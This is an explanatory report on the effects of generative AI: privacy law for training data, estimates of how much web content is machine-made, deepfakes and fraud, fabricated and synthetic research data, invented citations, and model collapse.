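Someone whose résumé or medical record is in a training set has a complaint about privacy, which copyright does little to address. In Europe, that person can turn to the GDPR, which requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. That basis can be consent, but it can also be "legitimate interest", which does not require asking anyone. To rely on legitimate interest, the company must show that it has a lawful aim, that it needs the data to achieve that aim, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

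The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interest. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it is insignificant. The board added that if a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model is not anonymous, using it later may be unlawful too.

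In May 2025, a German court in Cologne applied the balancing test to Meta and refused a consumer group's request to stop the company from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It refused partly because Meta had told users about its plan and given them a way to object. The decision came in urgent proceedings, so it is weaker authority than a judgment after a full trial. It is also hard to apply to scraped data, because a company that scrapes billions of web pages usually can't contact the people whose details are on them, as Meta could with its own users.

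In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build AI systems. That would make the law more predictable for companies, but some people would still never learn that a model was trained on their data.

### What a lawful use leaves unsettled

Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that downloads a pirated novel may owe thousands of dollars for keeping the file, while one that buys a second-hand copy for $5 and scans it owes nothing. The novelist did not agree to either use and earns nothing from the second-hand sale. The ruling does not address a novelist's objection that a company trained a competing product on the book.

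Defenders of the developers can argue that copyright was never meant to give authors everything they might want. It is a compromise between rewarding authors and letting the public use their work, so it includes exceptions. This argument has some force because democratic legislatures made the compromise. But it is weaker here than usual, because when Congress wrote the fair-use factors into law in 1976 and the EU passed its exception in 2019, neither was deciding what authors should receive from the developers of machines that can write books.

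The European opt-out also lets developers use work unless its owner objects. That is reasonable for a publisher with lawyers and a technical staff, but much less so for someone who wrote on a forum years ago and can't edit the site's robots.txt file. Credit is protected even less, since none of these decisions requires developers to name the people whose work they used. The Munich court also dismissed GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. Szpunar concedes that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

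Lawmakers could require AI developers to pay authors even where the law lets them train on works without permission. Belgium has a similar rule for certain online platforms, though it does not cover AI training. Authors and performers keep a right to payment from these platforms even after selling their other rights to a producer, and collecting societies claim the money on their behalf. Advocate General Szpunar found this arrangement compatible with EU law in principle, though not in every detail, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). If lawmakers created a similar right for AI training, dividing the money would still be difficult.

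## How much published content is now machine-made, and whom does it harm?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the web pages an automated crawler could read in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. Other estimates range from 10% to 74%, mainly because researchers count different pages and define machine-made text differently. None of these figures measures harm. A model-edited page may be accurate and useful, and a single fake nude can do lasting damage to the person it depicts.

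### How researchers recognise machine-made text

Most studies use a detector. Some detectors learn from labelled examples which patterns are typical of models, and others measure how predictable the wording is, since models tend to choose likely words.

A second method is to measure shifts in word frequency across a large batch of texts. Suppose "delve" appears in 0.1% of the abstracts that people write and 2% of those that models write. If it appears in 0.48% of new abstracts, the models' share is (0.48 − 0.1) ÷ (2 − 0.1), or 20%. In practice, researchers combine many words. They can use this method without accusing any particular writer, but it overestimates the share if people pick up the models' vocabulary.

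Watermarks are hidden patterns that a generator adds to its output, such as by slightly favouring certain words. Software with the right key can find them, but it misses all machine-made text from generators that don't add them. Counting disclosures of AI use misses even more. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 100 articles that a detector had flagged and found that only five disclosed any use of AI.

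### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Detectors wrongly flag some human writing (the false-positive rate) and catch only some machine writing (the detection rate). If both rates are known, a simple formula corrects the result:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector on English pages from before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake, and it flagged 4.5% of them. On test sets of fully machine-written English, it caught about 72.5%. If this detector flags 5% of a new batch, the corrected share is:

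(5 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5) = 0.7%

If about 74 of 10,000 pages are machine-written, the detector catches 53 of them and wrongly flags 447 human-written pages, so about nine in ten flags are mistakes. When machine text is common, correcting for the detector's errors raises the estimate instead of lowering it, and a flagged share of 30% becomes 37.5%.

The error rates also vary with the kind of page. The same detector flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language, possibly because of site templates. It caught only 36% of machine-written text in other languages. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a writer. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

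### Estimates for the web

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages. Most other studies look only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), sampled newly archived sites, while Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers articles. Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025) reports the highest figure and counts any page containing some AI text. Graphite and Ahrefs both sell marketing services or tools.

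| Study | What it counts | Sample | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language, corrected for errors | 5.1 million pages since 2019 | August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages | 10,000 pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | A subset of the same pages | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | 33 monthly samples | Mid-2025 | 35% |
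| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | 55,400 articles since 2020 | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI text | 900,000 pages | April 2025 | 74% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages entirely in English, more than three times Pew's 10%. Pew did not correct for detection errors, but its detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If the true share were 33%, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI-written pages to produce Pew's figure.

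Both teams used the same open detector from the company Pangram, but Visokay's team apparently set it to flag more pages. It also left out pages with under 500 characters of text, where AI text is less common. Its study was designed more carefully than Pew's, but its stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% is too narrow to reflect these doubts. Dolezal and colleagues also relied on Pangram, and Graphite used it as one of three detectors, so a flaw in Pangram's approach would affect most of the table.

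The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. A constant share of new articles would still raise the share of all pages as old pages disappear, but the rise should gradually slow. The acceleration probably comes from other kinds of page, such as shop listings, or from businesses using AI to rewrite old pages.

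AI text is most common on obscure commercial sites. It appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. On the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, the share is 27.5%, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most-linked ones. Dolezal and colleagues say similar web-wide studies of images and video are still needed.

### News, Wikipedia and reviews

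Russell and colleagues ran Pangram's AI-text detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. It flagged about 9%, mostly at small local papers. False positives can't explain much of this, since the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. Pangram's chief executive is one of the researchers, though, so the study isn't an independent test of the detector.

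The best-known estimate for Wikipedia comes from *The rise of AI-generated content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024). Detectors set to flag 1% of older articles flagged about 5% of new English ones, which suggests that at least 4% of the new articles were AI-generated. On Amazon, Pangram flagged about 3% of nearly 30,000 reviews of best-selling products in 2025. Both shares are small enough for modest errors in the false-positive rate to matter.

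### Published is not the same as seen

The gap between how much AI content is published and how much reaches an audience is clearest in music. On Deezer, a streaming service that scans new tracks for signs of AI, AI tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads in April 2026 but less than 3% of streams, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Deezer judged most of those streams to be fraudulent, probably played by bots. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads by July.

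Many people come across this music, although few seek it out. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, Deezer (2026) found that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. The company's records suggest that 57% of users have some, though a single track is presumably enough to count.

Users of Pangram's AI-detection browser extension shared data on 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words that they saw on five social media platforms, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. *As social networks fill up with AI slop* reports that the detector flagged 13.8% of all the posts, and about a quarter of long ones, as AI content. LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts and 62% of the flagged ones, so the implied rates are about 26% on LinkedIn and 8% on the other platforms combined. Among posts of more than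 250 words, the rate was 41% on LinkedIn and about 10% on Substack, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. People who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds, so the differences between platforms are more informative than the overall rate.

Search engines seem to filter out much AI writing. About half of new articles in 2025 were AI-written, but Graphite found that such articles made up 14% of the articles in Google's results and 18% of those that chatbots cited, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite also found that AI-written articles ranked lower when they did appear.

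More recent figures for chatbots are higher. Druck and Smith (2026), who work for Graphite, report in *RAG Collapse* that a detector flagged as AI-written 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions involved comparing products, businesses or places, which marketers write about heavily, so the share is probably lower for other questions. In their simulations, models also cited articles based on their own answers more often than other sources of similar quality. Chatbots could therefore bring AI writing readers that it did not get through search engines.

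### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, Umbach and colleagues (2024) found that 2.2% said somebody had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them. Thorn, an American child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that about one in 17 said they had been a victim. Self-reported figures can be too high or too low. For example, some victims never learn that an image exists.

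A widely available generator can produce such images in huge numbers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented.

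The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This can limit their spread, but the victim has to find the images first, and other people may already have saved them. A fake nude can humiliate the person it shows even if nobody believes it is real, so labelling it as AI-made would do little to help.

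### Fraud and political fakes

In early 2024, criminals used deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues on a video call to trick an employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into paying them about $25 million. One case can't show how common this fraud is, and victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

Ordinary phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into clicking a harmful link, is easier to test. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers. When a model had written and personalised the message, 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. Using a model also made personalised messages cheap enough to send in bulk.

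AI has also become common in political advertising. Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The multiple is so large mostly because the implied 2024 total is only about $60,000. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

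By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, Fortune reported. Some ads only used AI in place of stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Spending shows that campaigns find AI useful, but not how many voters the ads misled.

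### The people who have to sort through it

A person can use AI to generate a plausible submission in a minute that somebody else may need hours to recognise as worthless. In January 2026, the volunteers behind curl, a free program that moves data between computers, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. Only about one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real flaw. Ending the rewards discouraged spam, but it also meant that honest researchers were no longer paid for their reports.

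Since August 2025, Wikipedia's volunteers have allowed administrators to skip the usual week of discussion before deleting articles that show obvious signs of unreviewed AI writing. Journals and preprint servers have the same problem with AI-written papers.

Companies have to sort through this material too, though some helped to create it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn blocked billions of automated comment attempts within a few months and added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop". It is also removing its own "enhance your post" tool. Music streaming services generally divide royalties by share of plays, so fake listeners take income from real artists unless the service catches them.

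### Doubt about genuine evidence

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty politician can dismiss a real recording as AI-made. Legal scholars call this the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested it in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Among people who had read about a scandal, politicians who falsely called it misinformation kept more support than those who did not respond. The tactic did not work against video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before realistic video generators were widely available, so video may offer less protection now.

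### Have fears of mass deception outrun the evidence?

Sceptics can point to bad predictions, such as a 2022 Europol report's estimate, according to Axios, that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 uses of AI in elections, found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. On this view, misinformation depends mainly on how many people want to believe it, and supplying more changes little.

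Dolezal and colleagues tested several common fears about AI text on the web. They found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of false statements, though most American adults they surveyed believed there was one. They also found no significant loss of variety in writing style. But AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment.

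The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks because the researchers had only 33 months to compare, and much else about the web changed over that time. Russell and colleagues compared articles directly, checking 100 that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a fabricated quotation, in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written.

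If that difference held across the web, a rise in AI text from zero to 35% of new sites would add about 13 percentage points to the share of sites with a false claim. Dolezal's test might have missed an increase of that size, or AI text on ordinary websites may contain fewer invented claims because much of it is marketing copy with few facts to check. Even in newspapers, the 41% applies only to articles labelled AI-generated, not to those that mix human and AI writing. At the reputable papers whose opinion pages the team also studied, about 86% of flagged articles were mixed.

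The sceptics are probably right that AI has not yet caused mass political deception on the scale people feared. But the other harms don't depend on persuading large numbers of people. A fraudster needs only one victim, and a fake report can take up a volunteer's evening even if the volunteer never believes it.

### Do labels and watermarks help?

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file that shows how someone made or edited it. The main standard, C2PA, can show that a picture came from a particular camera or generator. But a screenshot of the picture doesn't keep the record, and many platforms strip or ignore it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was not real.

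A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot, though cropping, compression or deliberate editing may destroy it. Paraphrasing weakens watermarks in text, and Dolezal and colleagues describe them as easy to circumvent. Many developers have not used watermarks. Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined 50 image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in only 38% and visible deepfake labels in 18%.

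The EU's AI Act now requires both kinds of marking. Its transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption would cover many of the newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues flagged. China has required visible and embedded labels since September 2025.

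Even a label that stays attached may not have the intended effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people trust it less, whether it was true or false. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most people who saw an AI label believed it, but the arguments changed their minds just as much as they did without the label. Labels still let people know where something came from, which many want to know for its own sake. In Deezer's survey, 80% wanted labels on AI music.

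Dolezal and colleagues suggest verifying human work instead, and changing search and recommendation systems to favour it. This avoids having to catch every fake, but it could disadvantage people who lack the right equipment or need to stay anonymous. Platforms can also limit how far machine-made material spreads without asking users to judge it. Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), and plans to let listeners exclude such music from searches by the end of 2026.

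## How does fabricated data get into research?

Fabricated data usually enters research in one of three ways: a scientist invents it, a scientist mistakes someone else's invented data for real observations, or a study participant lets software answer for them. Generative models have made all three easier. Nobody knows how much fabricated data the literature contains, because the most convincing fakes go undetected.

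David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), and four colleagues discussed the problem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2025. They are concerned about deception and confusion, not synthetic data as such, which scientists have used for more than 60 years, as Resnik explains in NIEHS's *Synthetic data created by generative AI poses ethical challenges* (2025).

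### Honest uses and their limits

An environmental scientist can test a study design on synthetic data before paying for fieldwork, and a hospital can share artificial patient records instead of confidential ones. *Synthetic Health Data* describes synthetic data as a promising approach to skewed samples and rare conditions, where real records are scarce. Researchers in Ottawa have tested whether synthetic patients could make up for poor recruitment in clinical trials. They replaced some participants in nine completed breast cancer trials with synthetic ones, according to CHEO Research Institute's *Synthetic data could offer solutions for struggling clinical trials*. The aim is worthwhile, because when a trial is abandoned, the people who joined it have given their time for nothing.

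Synthetic patients can make evidence look stronger than it is. If a treatment helps 50 of 100 real patients, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A generator trained on those patients could add 900 more, and a naive calculation would then give a margin of about 3 points, although nobody has treated any more patients. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) finds that many existing and proposed uses of synthetic data are a poor fit for the problem they address.

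### Accident, recklessness and fraud

Resnik distinguishes accidental from deliberate misuse of synthetic data. Accidental misuse could occur if a laboratory posted artificial patient records for testing software, and a student later downloaded the file without its description and analysed the records as real. A watermark in the data could prevent that mistake, but Resnik doubts that it would always be enough, because scientists continue to cite retracted papers even when journals mark them clearly.

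*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* points out that misconduct rules generally excuse honest error but can still punish recklessness. A scientist who publishes ChatGPT's output without checking it could therefore be guilty of misconduct even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone.

Besides watermarks and detection software, Resnik proposes that journals, funders and universities define synthetic data and its acceptable uses, and that scientists sign an honour code certifying that their published data is real. Definitions would help with borderline cases, such as filling gaps in a dataset with statistical estimates. A determined fraudster will sign the honour code anyway, but it might make a careless author check where a file came from. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* (Spector-Bagdady, 2025) also argues for setting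 standards in advance. Resnik accepts that no technical solution will be perfect and ultimately relies on teaching scientists to behave well.

### Can experts or software spot a fake?

In November 2023, three Italian eye specialists reported that GPT-4 could produce a false clinical trial dataset supporting whatever conclusion they asked for. According to Hanson, it took only minutes. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, the medical researcher Matthias Wjst examined the data and objected that producing a credible fake was much harder than news reports implied.

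Wjst then joined some of the same specialists for a stricter test. Taloni (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, reports on 24 false datasets for three imaginary eye studies. The researchers made half with the standard GPT-4o model and half with a version they had customised to avoid detection, then looked for statistical anomalies and implausible records:

| | Standard version | Customised version |
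|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 12 | 12 |
| Tests that found signs of fabrication | 103 of 304 (34%) | 14 of 304 (5%) |

Four of the customised datasets passed as authentic. Wjst's objection therefore held for the standard model but not for a customised one used by experts who knew the tests. The team made the datasets in November 2024, and newer models may do better. However, besides running statistical tests, a journal can also ask for the original records and contact the hospital, and a fraudster would find that evidence much harder to fake.

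AI-generated images are hard to tell from real ones by eye. In a blind survey described in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, 250 scientists tried to distinguish real microscope images from AI-generated ones. Experts were right 40–51% of the time, no better than chance.

Developers can also train their models to refuse, although a fraudster can still use any model that doesn't. Anthropic tested how often models produced content that someone could use for fraud, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time and xAI's Grok-3 more than 30%, according to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*. Anthropic was comparing its own model with a competitor's, and newer models have since replaced both.

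### When software answers the survey

Researchers can collect fabricated data without knowing it. Many social scientists recruit people through online panels that pay a small sum per survey, so participants can earn more by letting a chatbot write their answers. In a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), about a third of participants on one such platform said they had used a chatbot to help with open-ended questions. Some may only have wanted help with wording, but their answers are still weaker evidence of what people think.

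An AI agent can complete an entire online survey. Westwood built one for *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). The agent took on an invented person's age, education and politics, and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, which use trick questions to catch bots and people who aren't reading. Each completed survey cost about five cents.

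Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough to change the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election, because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead is 30 people.

This experiment shows that standard checks can fail, but it does not measure how many AI agents are already answering surveys. Researchers can protect themselves by recruiting people by post or interviewing them in person, but both cost far more than an online panel.

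### Formulaic papers from real data

Some dubious papers use genuine data. NHANES, a long-running American government survey, combines interviews with medical examinations, and anyone can analyse the published results. In *PLOS Biology*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that followed one template, each linking one factor in NHANES to one health condition. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

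A large survey contains many coincidental links between variables. Under the usual statistical threshold, about 5% of tests on unrelated variables will show a link. Someone who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs will therefore get about 50 publishable results, all false. Suchak and colleagues took 28 of the papers, which reported links with depression, and corrected for the number of tests. Only 13 of the links remained statistically significant.

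Chatbots can write the analysis code and text for such papers, which makes the papers cheap to produce for paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. A later study by Spick and colleagues examined papers from 36 health datasets between 2014 and 2025. According to the GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), they used the trend before 2023 to forecast the number of papers and compared that with the number published. This comparison can show a change around the time chatbots arrived, but not which papers were produced with one. Paper mills could also have expanded for other reasons.

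### Invented citations

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist. These fake references are easier to count than false data, because a program can look each one up. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), researchers at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They classed a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find it in any of four databases.

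| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The rate rose tenfold, but from a very low base. The team found 4,046 invented references, or one in every 24,000. About 9% of those may be false alarms, since the system's precision was 91%. The Columbia audit covered only openly available biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), *Nature* has reported a much larger problem, with tens of thousands of 2025 publications that might contain invalid AI-generated references.

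Chatbots are the most likely cause of most of the increase, which began in mid-2024. That timing fits the usual delay between submission and publication after chatbots became popular. The team also mentions paper mills and changes in which journals the database includes. In one surgical journal, two authors appeared together on 11 papers, which contained 15 invented references in total and covered subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria.

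An invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's data is false. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two invented references, which looks more like careless use of a chatbot than wholesale fraud. But in a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented and attributed to real urologists, so anyone who relied on the paper would be trusting evidence that nobody had collected.

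The Columbia team recommends that publishers run the same kind of check before sending a paper to reviewers. Publishers have been slow to correct the papers already in print. At the time of the audit, they had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

### How one bad dataset spreads

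False data could change medical practice long before chatbots existed. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine that used records supposedly from 96,000 COVID patients, and the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Three of the study's authors retracted it within two weeks because Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, would not let independent reviewers see the records.

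Two datasets on Kaggle, Google's data-sharing site, have spread with little attention. One appears to describe stroke patients and the other people with diabetes. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) could not find out when, where, why or how anyone had collected either. The files contained thousands of duplicate patients and hardly any missing values, which is unusual for hospital records. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers called the data "likely to be simulated or fabricated", according to Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026). In the published abstract, they say only that nobody could verify the data. The study does not show that a generative model produced either dataset.

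Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had used these datasets to build models for predicting disease. Most of the studies recommended using the models in practice. There was evidence that three models had been used clinically, and two stroke-risk calculators were still publicly available online, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

Each new paper made the data look more credible. When Gibson and a colleague, Adrian Barnett, questioned one study, its author replied by citing 25 others that had used the same dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Some papers also named a source for the stroke data. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, and another credited health records from the consultancy McKinsey. The studies then appeared in 86 review articles,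 which Barnett describes as "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review check the original data.

A meta-analysis can make the damage worse because it combines the results of several studies and gives larger ones more weight. Suppose three genuine trials of 100 patients each find that a drug has no effect on deaths, and a fabricated trial of 700 finds that it cuts the death rate by 10 percentage points. Weighted by size, the combined result is a cut of 7 points, and a panel writing treatment guidelines could reasonably recommend the drug. The Columbia team also found invented references most often in reviews, at a rate 57% higher than in other papers.

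Retractions come late and don't reach everything built on the data. *Scientific Reports* has retracted at least five papers over these datasets, but the stroke data was still online and in use in July 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Researchers who used it in a new preprint defended their choice by calling it "widely adopted". Kaggle says that synthetic data is legitimate on its site and that these datasets are for developing and comparing software, not for medical research. That is a fair defence of hosting them, but a weak one when the descriptions don't tell users that the patients may be imaginary. Developers also train language models on published papers, so a chatbot may repeat a finding after the journal has retracted it.

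### More papers than moderators can check

Researchers post papers on arXiv, an online archive, before other scientists have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards. They received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. The monthly number then nearly doubled in only two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). That month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

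On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Gault (2026) reports that authors may use AI if they disclose it and the work meets arXiv's standards, but that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

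Submissions still rose by about 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too little to judge the policy, but the rise suggests that much of the growth comes from people who send one or two papers a month, whom the cap doesn't affect. Teams may also be splitting submissions among their members.

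An increase in papers doesn't necessarily mean an increase in fabrication. Suppose 400 of 20,000 monthly papers contain invented data. If the total doubles only because honest researchers work faster, there are still 400, and their share falls from 2% to 1%. If fraudsters double their output too, there are 800. The arXiv figures don't show whether the number of fabricated papers has grown. A thin paper isn't necessarily wrong, either. Splitting a sound study into three produces three sound papers, though moderators then have three times as many to check.

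Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers have. A scientist with AI tools may now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. The objection is strongest for a productive scientist whose third good paper has to wait a month. But if the cap were lifted without more moderators or better software, a large number of weak papers would delay that scientist's work anyway, and moderators would have less time to notice fabricated data.

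### Research without ethics review

Universities and hospitals normally require an ethics board to approve research on people. *Nature* reported in September 2025 that AI-generated medical data can bypass this review, according to a headline listed by WashU Medicine, the medical school of Washington University in St. Louis. In Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*, researchers there say that synthetic data frees them from seeking approval for each new study. They use software that turns real patients' records into an artificial copy with very similar statistics.

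The exemption from review exists because synthetic records describe no real person. American rules define a human subject as a living person whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, a study of search software, used clinical notes written by a language model. Its ethics statement says the study needed no approval because it involved no human subjects. Skipping review saves time, and using synthetic records may protect patients' privacy better than sharing their real ones.

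One objection to synthetic patient records is that they may still reveal something about real people. A generator can copy unusual patients too closely, and *Safeguarding biomedical AI* warns that people with rare diseases and members of small groups are especially exposed. If a hospital has treated only one teenager with a certain disorder, a synthetic teenager with the same disorder may share that patient's other diagnoses. A neighbour who knows about the disorder could then learn the other diagnoses. Someone might also work out that a person's record was in the training data. If all the records came from an HIV clinic, this would reveal that the person was a patient there.

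Differential privacy reduces these risks by limiting how much any one record can influence the generator, usually by adding random noise. The noise also obscures rare conditions, so it can remove the detail that made synthetic data attractive for studying them.

*Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* raises the other objection, that many of the people whose records trained the generator may never have agreed to that use, or to companies profiting from the result. Defenders can answer that hospitals already remove names and other identifying details from records and let researchers study them without asking each patient. That answer works for academic research but is less convincing when a company sells the generator, since a patient might accept the research and refuse the commercial use.

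Both objections apply more to building and releasing the synthetic dataset than to each later study. An ethics board could review the generator once, require a test for leaked records, and then let researchers use the output freely, which would keep most of the time saved. But the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI* (2025) reported that boards still had no widely shared best practice to follow. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) has since provided guidance on reviewing AI-related health research in general.

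Waivers could also make fabricated data harder to catch, because they leave journals without an approval number to check with the institution that issued it. Most of the papers that used the Kaggle datasets had no ethics statement, which should have prompted editors to ask whether the patients existed.

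## Does training on synthetic data damage later models?

Training on synthetic data can cause model collapse if each model learns mainly from the previous model's output and nobody keeps the original data. Leading developers don't train that way, and many add synthetic data because it improves their models. Models are more likely to lose rare material slowly than to fail suddenly, and that loss would probably hurt people whose languages have little text online more than it would hurt the big AI companies.

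### The simplest case

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the results. Two numbers, the average and the variance, describe the curve. The variance measures how spread out the heights are. The researcher then discards the measurements, draws 100 imaginary heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those and keeps repeating the process.

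Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average instead of the true one. With n samples per round, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each time:

Expected variance after k rounds = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

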